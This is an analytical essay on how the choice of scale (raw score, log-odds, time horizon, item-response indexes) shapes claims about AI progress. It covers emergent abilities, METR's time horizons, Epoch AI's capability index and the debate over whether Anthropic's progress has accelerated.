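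These results contradict the assumption that steps are independent and equally reliable. Self-conditioning cannot shorten an error-free run, because it begins only after the first mistake, but it matters for work in which a system could still repair an error. The loss of accuracy with longer text does shorten error-free runs, and it also means that a given gain in accuracy lengthens them by less. If the chance of a mistake grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, halving that chance throughout would lengthen runs by 41% instead of doubling them.

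In a separate experiment, Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words that models could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond about six. Among models that reason first, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If accuracy were the same at every step, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.990% per step and Claude-4 Sonnet's to 99.948%. The fivefold difference in length would then correspond to a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. A test made up of single steps would need about 14,500 items to separate the two models by two standard errors. Long tasks therefore reveal differences that a single-step test of ordinary size would miss, whichever scale is used to report the results.

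A model can add numbers in groups, so processing 2,176 words need not take 2,176 sequential operations. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where the plan may change along the way. They also describe the diminishing returns per step as real, so their case for calling the slowdown an illusion rests on the further claim that a system's value depends on the length of the tasks it can complete.

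### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same formula can turn gradual improvement into a leap. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. The gains per token shrink (10, 5 and 4 points), while the gains on whole answers grow (24, 25 and 31 points, calculated before rounding).

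The contrast is greater for weak models. If accuracy per token rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%, whole-answer scores rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8% and 11%. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would score zero nine times in ten. An observer would see no ability for a while and then a rapid rise.

The ratio g″/g′ in the condition for a reversal is (L − 1)/p for answers of L tokens, where p is the accuracy per token. At ten tokens and 90% accuracy per token, the ratio is 10, compared with 8.9 for converting the series to log-odds. Whole-answer scoring therefore bends the series slightly more than the log-odds conversion does, and the effect grows with answer length.

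*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many such cases result from how answers are scored. It assumed that a model's error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows, then showed that scoring each answer as a whole turns this curve into a sharp one.

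"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. With whole-answer scoring, the ability to get four- or five-digit answers right appeared abruptly. The improvement became smooth when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer. Under the strict scoring with many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

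They also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases used exact match or multiple choice, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two measures. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models. Their sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability that a model assigns to the right option. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by counting a set of images as correct only if the network classified every image correctly.

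The pⁿ formula explains only the exact-match cases. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets credit when it gives the right option the highest probability, so a tiny change in probability can flip its answer from wrong to right. Over thousands of questions, accuracy should still rise gradually, unless many answers flip at about the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on successive tokens are not independent, and they do not claim that models can never acquire an ability suddenly. Token edit distance does more than rescale the old scores, because it uses information about each digit that exact match discards. It also has its own arbitrary features. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, objects that a single wrong digit can put a sum out by 7,000 and still count as only one error. Wei and colleagues had also checked three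 tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) provides further evidence that scoring alone does not explain sharp rises in performance. Wu and Lo tested 56 models with a continuous score based on the probability each model gave to the right option. Progress was smooth on one set of questions about Persian, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but MMLU and an arithmetic test still showed a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

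When Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty, they found that the flat stretch contained two opposite trends. As scale increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, in a U shape, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. For example, if four successively larger models score 50, 60, 55 and 80 on easy questions and 30, 20, 25 and 45 on hard ones, their average scores are 40, 40, 40 and 62.5. Separating the questions can remove that jump, but rescaling the average cannot, because a flat stretch stays flat on every scale.

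One hard MMLU question, about the direction in which heat "doesn't flow", shows how a larger model can do worse. The small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to an option that would have been correct without the negation. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the word "doesn't" will do worse than one that guesses at random.

The sorting may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. The weakest models spread their probabilities almost evenly, so nearly all questions start close to chance. The questions that somewhat stronger models then got wrong are classified as hard, which guarantees some decline in that group. Wu and Lo also located each jump by eye. But the continuous score shows the jumps on MMLU and arithmetic before any sorting, so that finding does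 not depend on the groups.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the sudden appearance of abilities one of the most interesting effects of scale, but reports that researchers dispute how sudden it is. Both explanations can be right, for different tasks.

None of these curves shows progress over calendar time. The four GPT-3 models span a 500-fold range in size, and Wu and Lo plot scores against the logarithm of training computation. The pace of progress over time also depends on how quickly developers scale up, as it does when ImageNet error is plotted against computation.

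### METR's time horizon and the raw score behind it

METR's time horizon also measures task length, but in human working time instead of steps, and the series does run over release dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the horizon at 50% and 80% success. METR fits an S-shaped curve in which the log-odds of a model's success are α(ln h − ln t), where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and α determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

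This curve differs from pⁿ, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute and would always make the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The first published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. Factors other than length must therefore make some short tasks hard for the model and some long ones easy.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plots the share of METR's tasks that each model completed. Over time, this raw score follows nearly the same path as the logarithm of the time horizon, with about six percentage points corresponding to one doubling of the horizon. Raw scores of 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% would look like steady progress, while the horizon would double at each step and grow eightfold overall.

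The match is this close partly because every model attempts the whole suite, so the number of tasks a model completes contains nearly all the information that the fitted curve uses. The other reason is that task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of length contains about 6% of the tasks, the suite spans nearly 17 doublings, roughly from one second to 29 hours, and a model whose horizon doubles completes about another 6% of the tasks. The relation bends at a raw score of about 25%, where the tasks change from very short to longer, and Lewis connects this bend with the apparent acceleration of 2024.

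An earlier post, *How to game the METR plot*, suggested that the horizon might add little to plain accuracy. But the match between the two does not make the raw score the more natural scale. The raw score is nearly linear because the tasks are evenly spaced. If METR added many more long tasks, a doubling of the horizon at that end would add more than six points and the raw score would start to accelerate, while the horizon should stay about the same. The horizon at least refers to something outside the suite, namely how long people take.

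The two scales differ most for recent models. By Lewis's figures, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every minute counts as the same amount of progress, this gain of 426 minutes exceeds all the progress AI had made up to and including Opus 4.5. The same gain is about 1.3 doublings of the horizon, or roughly eight percentage points of raw score.

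Lewis regards the literal reading as absurd. In any series that doubles at regular intervals from a small start, the gain over slightly more than one doubling time exceeds all earlier gains combined, so the reading does not depend on anything unusual about Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models likewise made their larger gain later. By Epoch AI's multiples, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was slightly smaller in doublings than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (4.6 versus 5.2) but about 25 times larger in minutes.

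The step to Opus 4.6 is also poorly measured. Lewis finds that on the 80% horizon it was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper end of Opus 4.5's uncertainty range at 2.3 times its estimate, and Opus 4.6's estimate is only slightly higher, at 2.45 times Opus 4.5's. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the suite was nearly saturated by early 2026.

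Changes to the fitting method can also change the scale unevenly. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It affected earlier models less, so it slightly reduced the measured growth. Lowering all horizons by the same proportion would only have changed the unit, without affecting measured growth.

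Lewis found that if the data are changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, although the 80% horizon rises. A true change of scale would preserve the order of the scores, but here better results produce a lower horizon. The horizon therefore follows the raw score closely but is not a strict function of it.

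### Whether working time is the right unit

Lewis offers an explanation for the exponential that has little to do with AI. As tasks get harder, the time people need for them grows exponentially, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of the time a less able one does. Psychologists who study response times often find this kind of pattern. METR found that, on tasks from maintaining its code, its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired, but few would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

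On this view, a steady gain in ability makes the horizon grow exponentially, and taking the logarithm recovers the steady gain. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, all the horizons would be half as long, but no verdict on acceleration would change. The scale would be distorted only if the people who did the long tasks had been faster or slower than those who did the short ones.

The argument for keeping the horizon in hours is that employers pay for labour by time, so a system that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth twice as much. Sinha and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring length to accuracy, and Lewis calls it a reasonable proposal. A system that succeeds at half of its 719-minute tasks completes about six hours of human work per attempt on average, compared with 2.4 hours for 293-minute tasks. For a customer who can use only whole tasks, the step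 to Opus 4.6 could be worth more than all the earlier gains combined.

How closely a system's value tracks the length of task it can complete depends on whether customers can divide the work. If they can split a twelve-hour job into three equal parts and check each part quickly, a system with a four-hour horizon is useful for the whole job. A twelve-hour horizon then saves two rounds of checking, which may be worth far less than eight hours of labour. If customers can check only the finished product, or if dividing the job takes nearly as long as doing it, value is closer to proportional to length.

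METR (2026) explains that the horizon, though expressed as a length of time, refers to the amount of human labour a system can replace in one sequence, not to how long the system can work unattended. It adds that many readers overstate the measure's precision. A co-author of METR's original study, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that the team had needed a measure people could interpret, even though it uses the data inefficiently.

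Evidence from actual work is mixed. As the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Even the largest gain is far smaller than the fivefold rise in the horizon. But Lewis also reports that some programmers have stopped writing code by hand, and that change doesn't appear as a break in the horizon's trend either.

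## Testing claimed accelerations on ratings and capability indexes

Every test covers a limited range of ability, so measuring progress over a long period requires joining tests together. Ratings and capability indexes do this by placing all systems on one scale. Their scores have no upper limit, so they seem to avoid the ceilings that determined the verdict on MMLU, but they depend on assumptions about how to join the tests. The best-known claims that AI progress has accelerated rely on these assumptions.

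### From test scores to index points

An item response model works like an Elo system in which tests take the place of opponents. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses this equation for a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, or how steeply scores on it rise with capability. The link function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Converting both sides to log-odds gives:

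ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can also compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

If α were the same for every benchmark, this would be Elo's equation in different units, and each unit of C would multiply the odds by the same factor on every test. But α varies across benchmarks in the ECI, so one extra unit of C takes a model from 50% to 73% where α is 1 and from 50% to 82% where α is 1.5. An ECI point therefore doesn't multiply the odds by a fixed factor, and comparing gains across benchmarks relies on the fitted values of α.

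The zero point and unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, but they don't affect whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so the pace between these two models is 17.7 points a year in every edition of the index. Any finding of acceleration depends on where the fit places the other models relative to these two.

### Draws between chess engines

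In chess, for example, ratings can level off even though the scale has no maximum. A draw counts as half a win, and games between near-perfect engines nearly always end in draws because neither side makes the mistake the other needs to win.

Suppose the stronger of two engines wins nine out of ten decisive games. The lead that Elo gives it depends heavily on how many games are decisive:

| Share of games that end in a draw, % | Stronger engine's score, % | Lead in Elo points |
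|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 382 |
| 50 | 70 | 147 |
| 90 | 54 | 28 |
| 98 | 50.8 | 6 |

Rating gains can also have a hard limit. If a perfect player would beat today's best engine in only 4% of games and draw the rest, it would score 52%, a lead of 14 rating points. No later engine could score higher against today's best, so progress measured by such matches would have to slow.

Organisers of engine tournaments avoid this problem by starting games from unbalanced positions, in which one side already has a moderate advantage. Suppose the engines in the last row of the table play such positions from both sides. The stronger engine wins 60% of its games and draws the rest when it has the advantage, and draws 70% and loses the rest when it has the disadvantage. Its average score is 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 53 rating points instead of 6.

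Neither engine has improved, so anyone who joined the old ratings to the new ones would see a false acceleration. The new ratings may also measure a slightly different skill, because two engines this good would never reach such positions from the normal start. The same problem arises in capability indexes whenever new benchmarks replace those that the best models have nearly solved.

### The bend of April 2024

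Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. After trying 5,000 dates for the break, it settled on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

Epoch AI then resampled the data to see how much the result could vary. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Progress therefore sped up on this scale in nearly all resamples, but the size and date of the change are uncertain.

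A single straight line fits the same 17 records almost as well, accounting for 94.1% of the variance compared with 96.5% for the two lines. It rises by 10.9 points a year. Epoch AI compared the two fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters, and found odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the two lines. The usual correction for small samples reduces those odds to about 4 to 1.

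The early pace also depends on where the series starts. The table shows the effect of leaving out the oldest records while keeping the break at 8 April 2024.

| First record included | Records | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

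The four oldest records span only 97 days, during which the top index score rose by 14.6 points. It then rose by 7.2 points in the year to GPT-4, but by only 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Marcus saw the same flat stretch on MMLU. The average of 8.3 points a year therefore combines a period of rapid growth with one of very little growth.

Leaving out the early records makes the acceleration larger, so those records did not create it. But much of the contrast in pace comes from how little the record rose in the year after GPT-4, and GPT-4's score is uncertain. Its range, from 114.6 to 132.7, covers more than two years of progress at the early pace.

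The bend could also come from the scale. The two fitted lines meet at about 129 points. If a point below 129 stood for 1.85 times as much capability as a point above it, progress would have been steady throughout. As with any single rising series, the records alone cannot rule this out.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's study of April 2026, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, tested the finding more thoroughly. It used four measures:

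- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from individual questions on several tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch AI built the last two with the same kind of item response model as the ECI. For WeirdML it first corrected each accuracy for guessing and for the highest attainable score, as in the MMLU case.

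It then fitted eight curves to each series: a single straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, several curves that bend upwards, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. The main measure was the curve's average error over the next six months. Epoch AI then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the days in a daily series, would change which curve ranked first.

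Progress accelerated on the first three measures. The best predictions came from the pair of lines, in which reasoning models start from a higher level and improve two to three times as fast as the others. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not determine a growth rate. The conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

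A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent training at work with so few attempts and no tools. It adds that the series has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could have gone undetected.

The agreement between the three measures is weaker support than it looks. All three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. They also all rely on the logistic curve, so their agreement cannot confirm that choice of scale. However, WeirdML shows that the logistic curve alone does not produce a bend.

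While the ECI record rose by its steady 14 points a year after September 2024, the best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The non-reasoning record rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next twelve months, up to GPT-4.5. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore also sped up in 2024, so reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

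### How new benchmarks could bend the index

Another explanation, from a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critic puts their fitted discrimination at about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks. On a test with higher discrimination, the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score.

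The ECI's equation should correct for this. If capability rises by one unit a year, and α is 1 on the old benchmarks and 2 on the new ones, log-odds will rise by 1 a year on the old benchmarks and 2 on the new ones. Dividing each by its own α gives one unit a year in both cases, so the change of benchmarks doesn't affect the measured rate of progress.

The correction works only if the fit estimates α correctly, which requires models tested on both old and new benchmarks. If two models score 50% and 62% on an old benchmark and 50% and 73% on a new one, the gap in log-odds is twice as wide on the new one, so its α must be twice as large. But a model strong enough to score well on a new benchmark is often close to the ceiling of the old ones, and a weaker model may score near zero on the new one, so few pairs of models are informative about both.

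With so little evidence, some fitted slopes would be absurdly high or low. Modellers therefore add a penalty that pulls the slopes towards a common value. In the mathematics index, Epoch AI chose the penalty so that 95% of the slopes would fall within a factor of ten of the median. Such a penalty makes the estimates more stable but also shrinks real differences between tests.

The critic found that without the penalty, the new benchmarks' discrimination is about twice that of the old ones, rather than 1.5 times. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, steady progress of one unit a year will look like 1.33 units a year after the switch to the new benchmarks. That would account for part of the measured ratio of 1.85 and leave a real speedup of about 1.4. This rough estimate probably overstates the distortion, because the index used old and new benchmarks side by side for a time, and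 slopes fitted without a penalty to a few models tend to be exaggerated.

If the new benchmarks lean towards reasoning, the index gives more weight to the skill in which the newest models improved most. No fitted slope can correct for that, because the rise in scores is real and this part of the argument is about whether to call it general capability. Epoch AI is confident that the ECI tracks a single underlying factor but concedes that the factor is hard to interpret.

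The critic's account fits two of Epoch AI's other results. WeirdML is a single test, so its trend can't be affected by a switch to newer benchmarks, and it shows no bend. The mathematics index has one component from before 2024, which discriminates between models 30–40% less sharply than the later ones, and the critic judges the index's bend to be smaller than the ECI's. The late speedup among non-reasoning models also fits, because sharper tests would widen the measured gaps between all models, whether they reason or not.

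### The handover in METR's task suite

METR's series supports the argument less well. The critic attributes the speedup in the series to the switch from brief software actions to HCAST, a set of longer software tasks, at a raw score of about 25%. Small gains in reliability have a larger effect on long tasks, so progress would seem to speed up at the switch.

The dates of the handover and the bend do not match. According to Epoch AI's copy of METR's original data, GPT-4 already had an average score of 36% in March 2023. From then until October 2024, the record horizon doubled 1.5 times a year, no faster than before GPT-4. It then doubled 2.8 times a year until GPT-5 in August 2025. If the handover lies near 25% in that version of the suite too, the bend came about a year and a half after it. The fitting method may explain part of the delay, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so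 results on the short ones keep affecting a model's horizon.

There is better evidence that the choice of tasks affects the size of the measured speedup. On the original data, Epoch AI found a 40% speedup starting in October 2024. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* reported that the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. On a logarithmic scale, the pace slightly more than doubled. The two analyses use different break dates, so the change of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

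A test that stayed the same throughout would avoid the problem. The Connections puzzles are one such test, so new benchmarks cannot have caused the jump from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview on them. That jump supports Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models started from a higher level, though only for one kind of puzzle.

### What another link function would change

Using the logistic curve is a convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well, but they space the same scores differently. The table uses four scores that are one unit apart on the logistic curve and shows the gains between them on three alternatives.

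| Link function | 50% to 73.1% | 73.1% to 88.1% | 88.1% to 95.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal curve | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Progress that is steady on the logistic curve slows down on the next two and speeds up on the last. The last two curves are asymmetric. The complementary log-log curve approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%, and the log-log curve does the reverse.

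The effect on a whole index is smaller, because the frontier moves from one benchmark to the next and each benchmark contributes mostly the middle of its range, where the curves differ least. The critic accepts that another link function would leave the broad shape of the ECI unchanged and notes that the index correlates at 0.97 with the models' rank order. But this correlation is only weak support for an acceleration, because a single straight line fits the records almost as well as two lines do, and a correlation this high is compatible with either.

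A more serious problem is that the ECI relies on the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. This assumption makes it possible to distinguish a steeper benchmark curve from faster progress. Without it, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any scale that preserves that order would be as good as the ECI.

The evidence favours a real acceleration in mathematics and programming during 2024. The bend appears on several measures, predicts later scores better than a straight line does, and coincides with a jump on at least one unchanged test. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, because the penalty on slopes and the mix of new benchmarks both raise the ECI's estimate.

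### Anthropic's index before METR's report

A second claim of acceleration concerns a single company, Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI. It uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so AECI points do not match Epoch AI's. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an unusually high AECI score for a new model, Mythos Preview.

The estimated speedup depended heavily on the date of the break. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5. If it came one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Both estimates used the same scores and scale. Only two months of data followed the later break, so a single model determined the new slope.

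Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one model has little effect on the best estimate of a trend. He suggested that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, or that it might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* added that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, had returned to the earlier straight line.

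### METR's estimate of November 2026

METR spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

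METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the interval. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR estimated that current progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The table sorts the known changes, including the earlier dispute over the break date, by what they alter.

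| Change in the analysis | What it alters | Ratio of new pace to old |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Anthropic's unreleased models | Data | From 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Adding other laboratories' models | Data | Down to 1.4 |
| Moving the break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (April scores) | Division into periods | From 1.86 to 4.28 |
| Analysing the benchmarks differently | Scale, data or both | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Adding models mainly changes the data, although refitting the index with them can also shift its scale slightly. Changing the link function, the penalty on slopes or any correction for faulty items would change the scale directly. The choice of benchmarks affects both the data and the scale, because it changes which results count and which skills raise a model's score. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 but doesn't break it down by choice, so how much of it comes from the scale is unclear. At the lower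 end, there would be hardly any acceleration. That value falls outside METR's confidence interval, which suggests that the interval does not cover all these choices.

The unreleased models matter because Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, which extends the recent period by several months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the earlier figure of 1.7 came from the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. thezvi thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single step up at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but not once the internal models are added.

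Epoch AI's public index helps explain why other labs' models lower the ratio. The table uses the best score available on each of three dates, first among Anthropic's models and then among all models in Epoch AI's data.

| Models | 29 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9, then 22.4 | 1.7 |
| All developers' | 126.5 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8, then 18.0 | 1.2 |

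Anthropic held the record on the first and last dates, with Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, so its series and the overall record series start and end at the same scores. They differ only in the middle, when Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5. Part of Anthropic's acceleration therefore came from catching up, as Todd had suggested before METR's investigation.

This comparison uses public models and only three scores per series. Anthropic's ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.1 across the 90% interval for its middle score (145.2 to 148.3). The comparison also does not show that the higher ratio is wrong. Other companies' scores are irrelevant to how fast Anthropic improves its own models, but they are needed to judge whether the whole field has accelerated.

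As with the ECI, progress on AECI would have been steady if each point above the October 2025 level represented about half as much capability as each point below it. Ruling that out requires evidence from outside the index. METR had such evidence, including measures of training efficiency and staff surveys, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR had found most informative.

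The remaining surveys are weak support. Employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also acknowledged that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the ratio too high, while further automation of research could make it too low.

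ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at twice the old pace, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that the company has probably crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, so using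 an unusually slow period as the baseline would make the company seem closer to the threshold than it is.

Cotra also uses the ratio to estimate how much AI speeds up the researchers themselves, and this step magnifies any error in the scale. She reasons that computing power for training still grows at its old rate, so better methods must supply the whole speedup. If methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to advance three times as fast to double the total. She then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, so the labour speedup is three squared, or nine. On the same assumptions, a ratio of 1.4 would imply a labour speedup of about 3, and the range from 1.1 to 2.9 would imply speedups from 1.4 to 23.

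## Choosing between scales that disagree

When two scales lead to opposite verdicts, an analyst needs a reason beyond the scores themselves to choose between them. The most common reason is predictive accuracy. If a straight line on some scale keeps predicting later scores, the scale is useful for extrapolation, regardless of what equal steps on it mean. Epoch AI used this reasoning when it ranked its eight curves by how well they forecast.

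### Judging forecasts on one measure

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, a forecaster predicted that it would score 79.4% on MMLU. The forecaster first estimated GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computation and data. The forecaster then converted that loss into an MMLU score using a straight line fitted to earlier models.

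GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the forecaster had predicted 79.4%. The forecaster considered the prediction fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the true score. A reader objected that it implied an error rate of 20.6%, which is 51% higher than GPT-4's actual 13.6%. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the 7-point gap against the score and the second measures it against the error rate.

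An earlier forecast shows why the choice of measure matters. In mid-2021, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) predicted what the best MMLU score would be in June 2022.

| Forecast | Predicted, % | Actual, % | Miss in points | Excess errors predicted | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, June 2022 | 57 | 68 | 11 | 34% | 0.47 |
| Forecast for GPT-4 | 79.4 | 86.4 | 7 | 51% | 0.50 |

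The GPT-4 forecast was closer in percentage points but further off on the other two measures. Comparing forecasts made on different scales therefore requires converting them all back into scores and choosing one measure of error, preferably before the results arrive.

Forecasts that give a probability for each possible score avoid much of this difficulty. We can compare two such forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the score that occurred. This ratio is the same on every increasing scale, because a change of scale stretches both forecasts equally at that score. The superforecasters had considered a score as high as 68% very unlikely, which was a mistake on any scale.

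### Testing straight lines on the earlier series

The ImageNet, MMLU and mathematics series can be used for a small test. For each series and scale, the table shows the result of drawing a straight line through two scores, extending it to the date of a third and converting the value back to a percentage. The MMLU line runs from the fine-tuned GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Score to predict | Actual, % | Raw score | Log-odds | Log error | 1/error |
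|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5, July 2017 | 97.8 | over 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| ImageNet top-1, 2019 | 88.4 | over 100 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 86.9 |
| MMLU, o1 | 92.3 | over 100 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 90.6 |
| Mock AIME, GPT-5 | 91 | 94.3 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| FrontierMath, GPT-5 | 27 | 28.4 | 34.6 | 27.4 | 26.6 |

The raw score does worst, with three impossible forecasts. The average miss is 3.2 points for log-odds and 1.2 for both log error and the reciprocal. When the misses are measured in log-odds instead, the reciprocal has a smaller miss than log error, 0.13 compared with 0.20.

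This is weak evidence for the reciprocal. Most of these series attracted attention because progress seemed to slow, and the reciprocal always gives the lowest of the four forecasts for a rising series. Other scales give better forecasts for series known for a sudden jump. On the Connections puzzles, for example, all four forecasts would have been below o1-preview's 87.1%, and the log-odds forecast would have been the closest.

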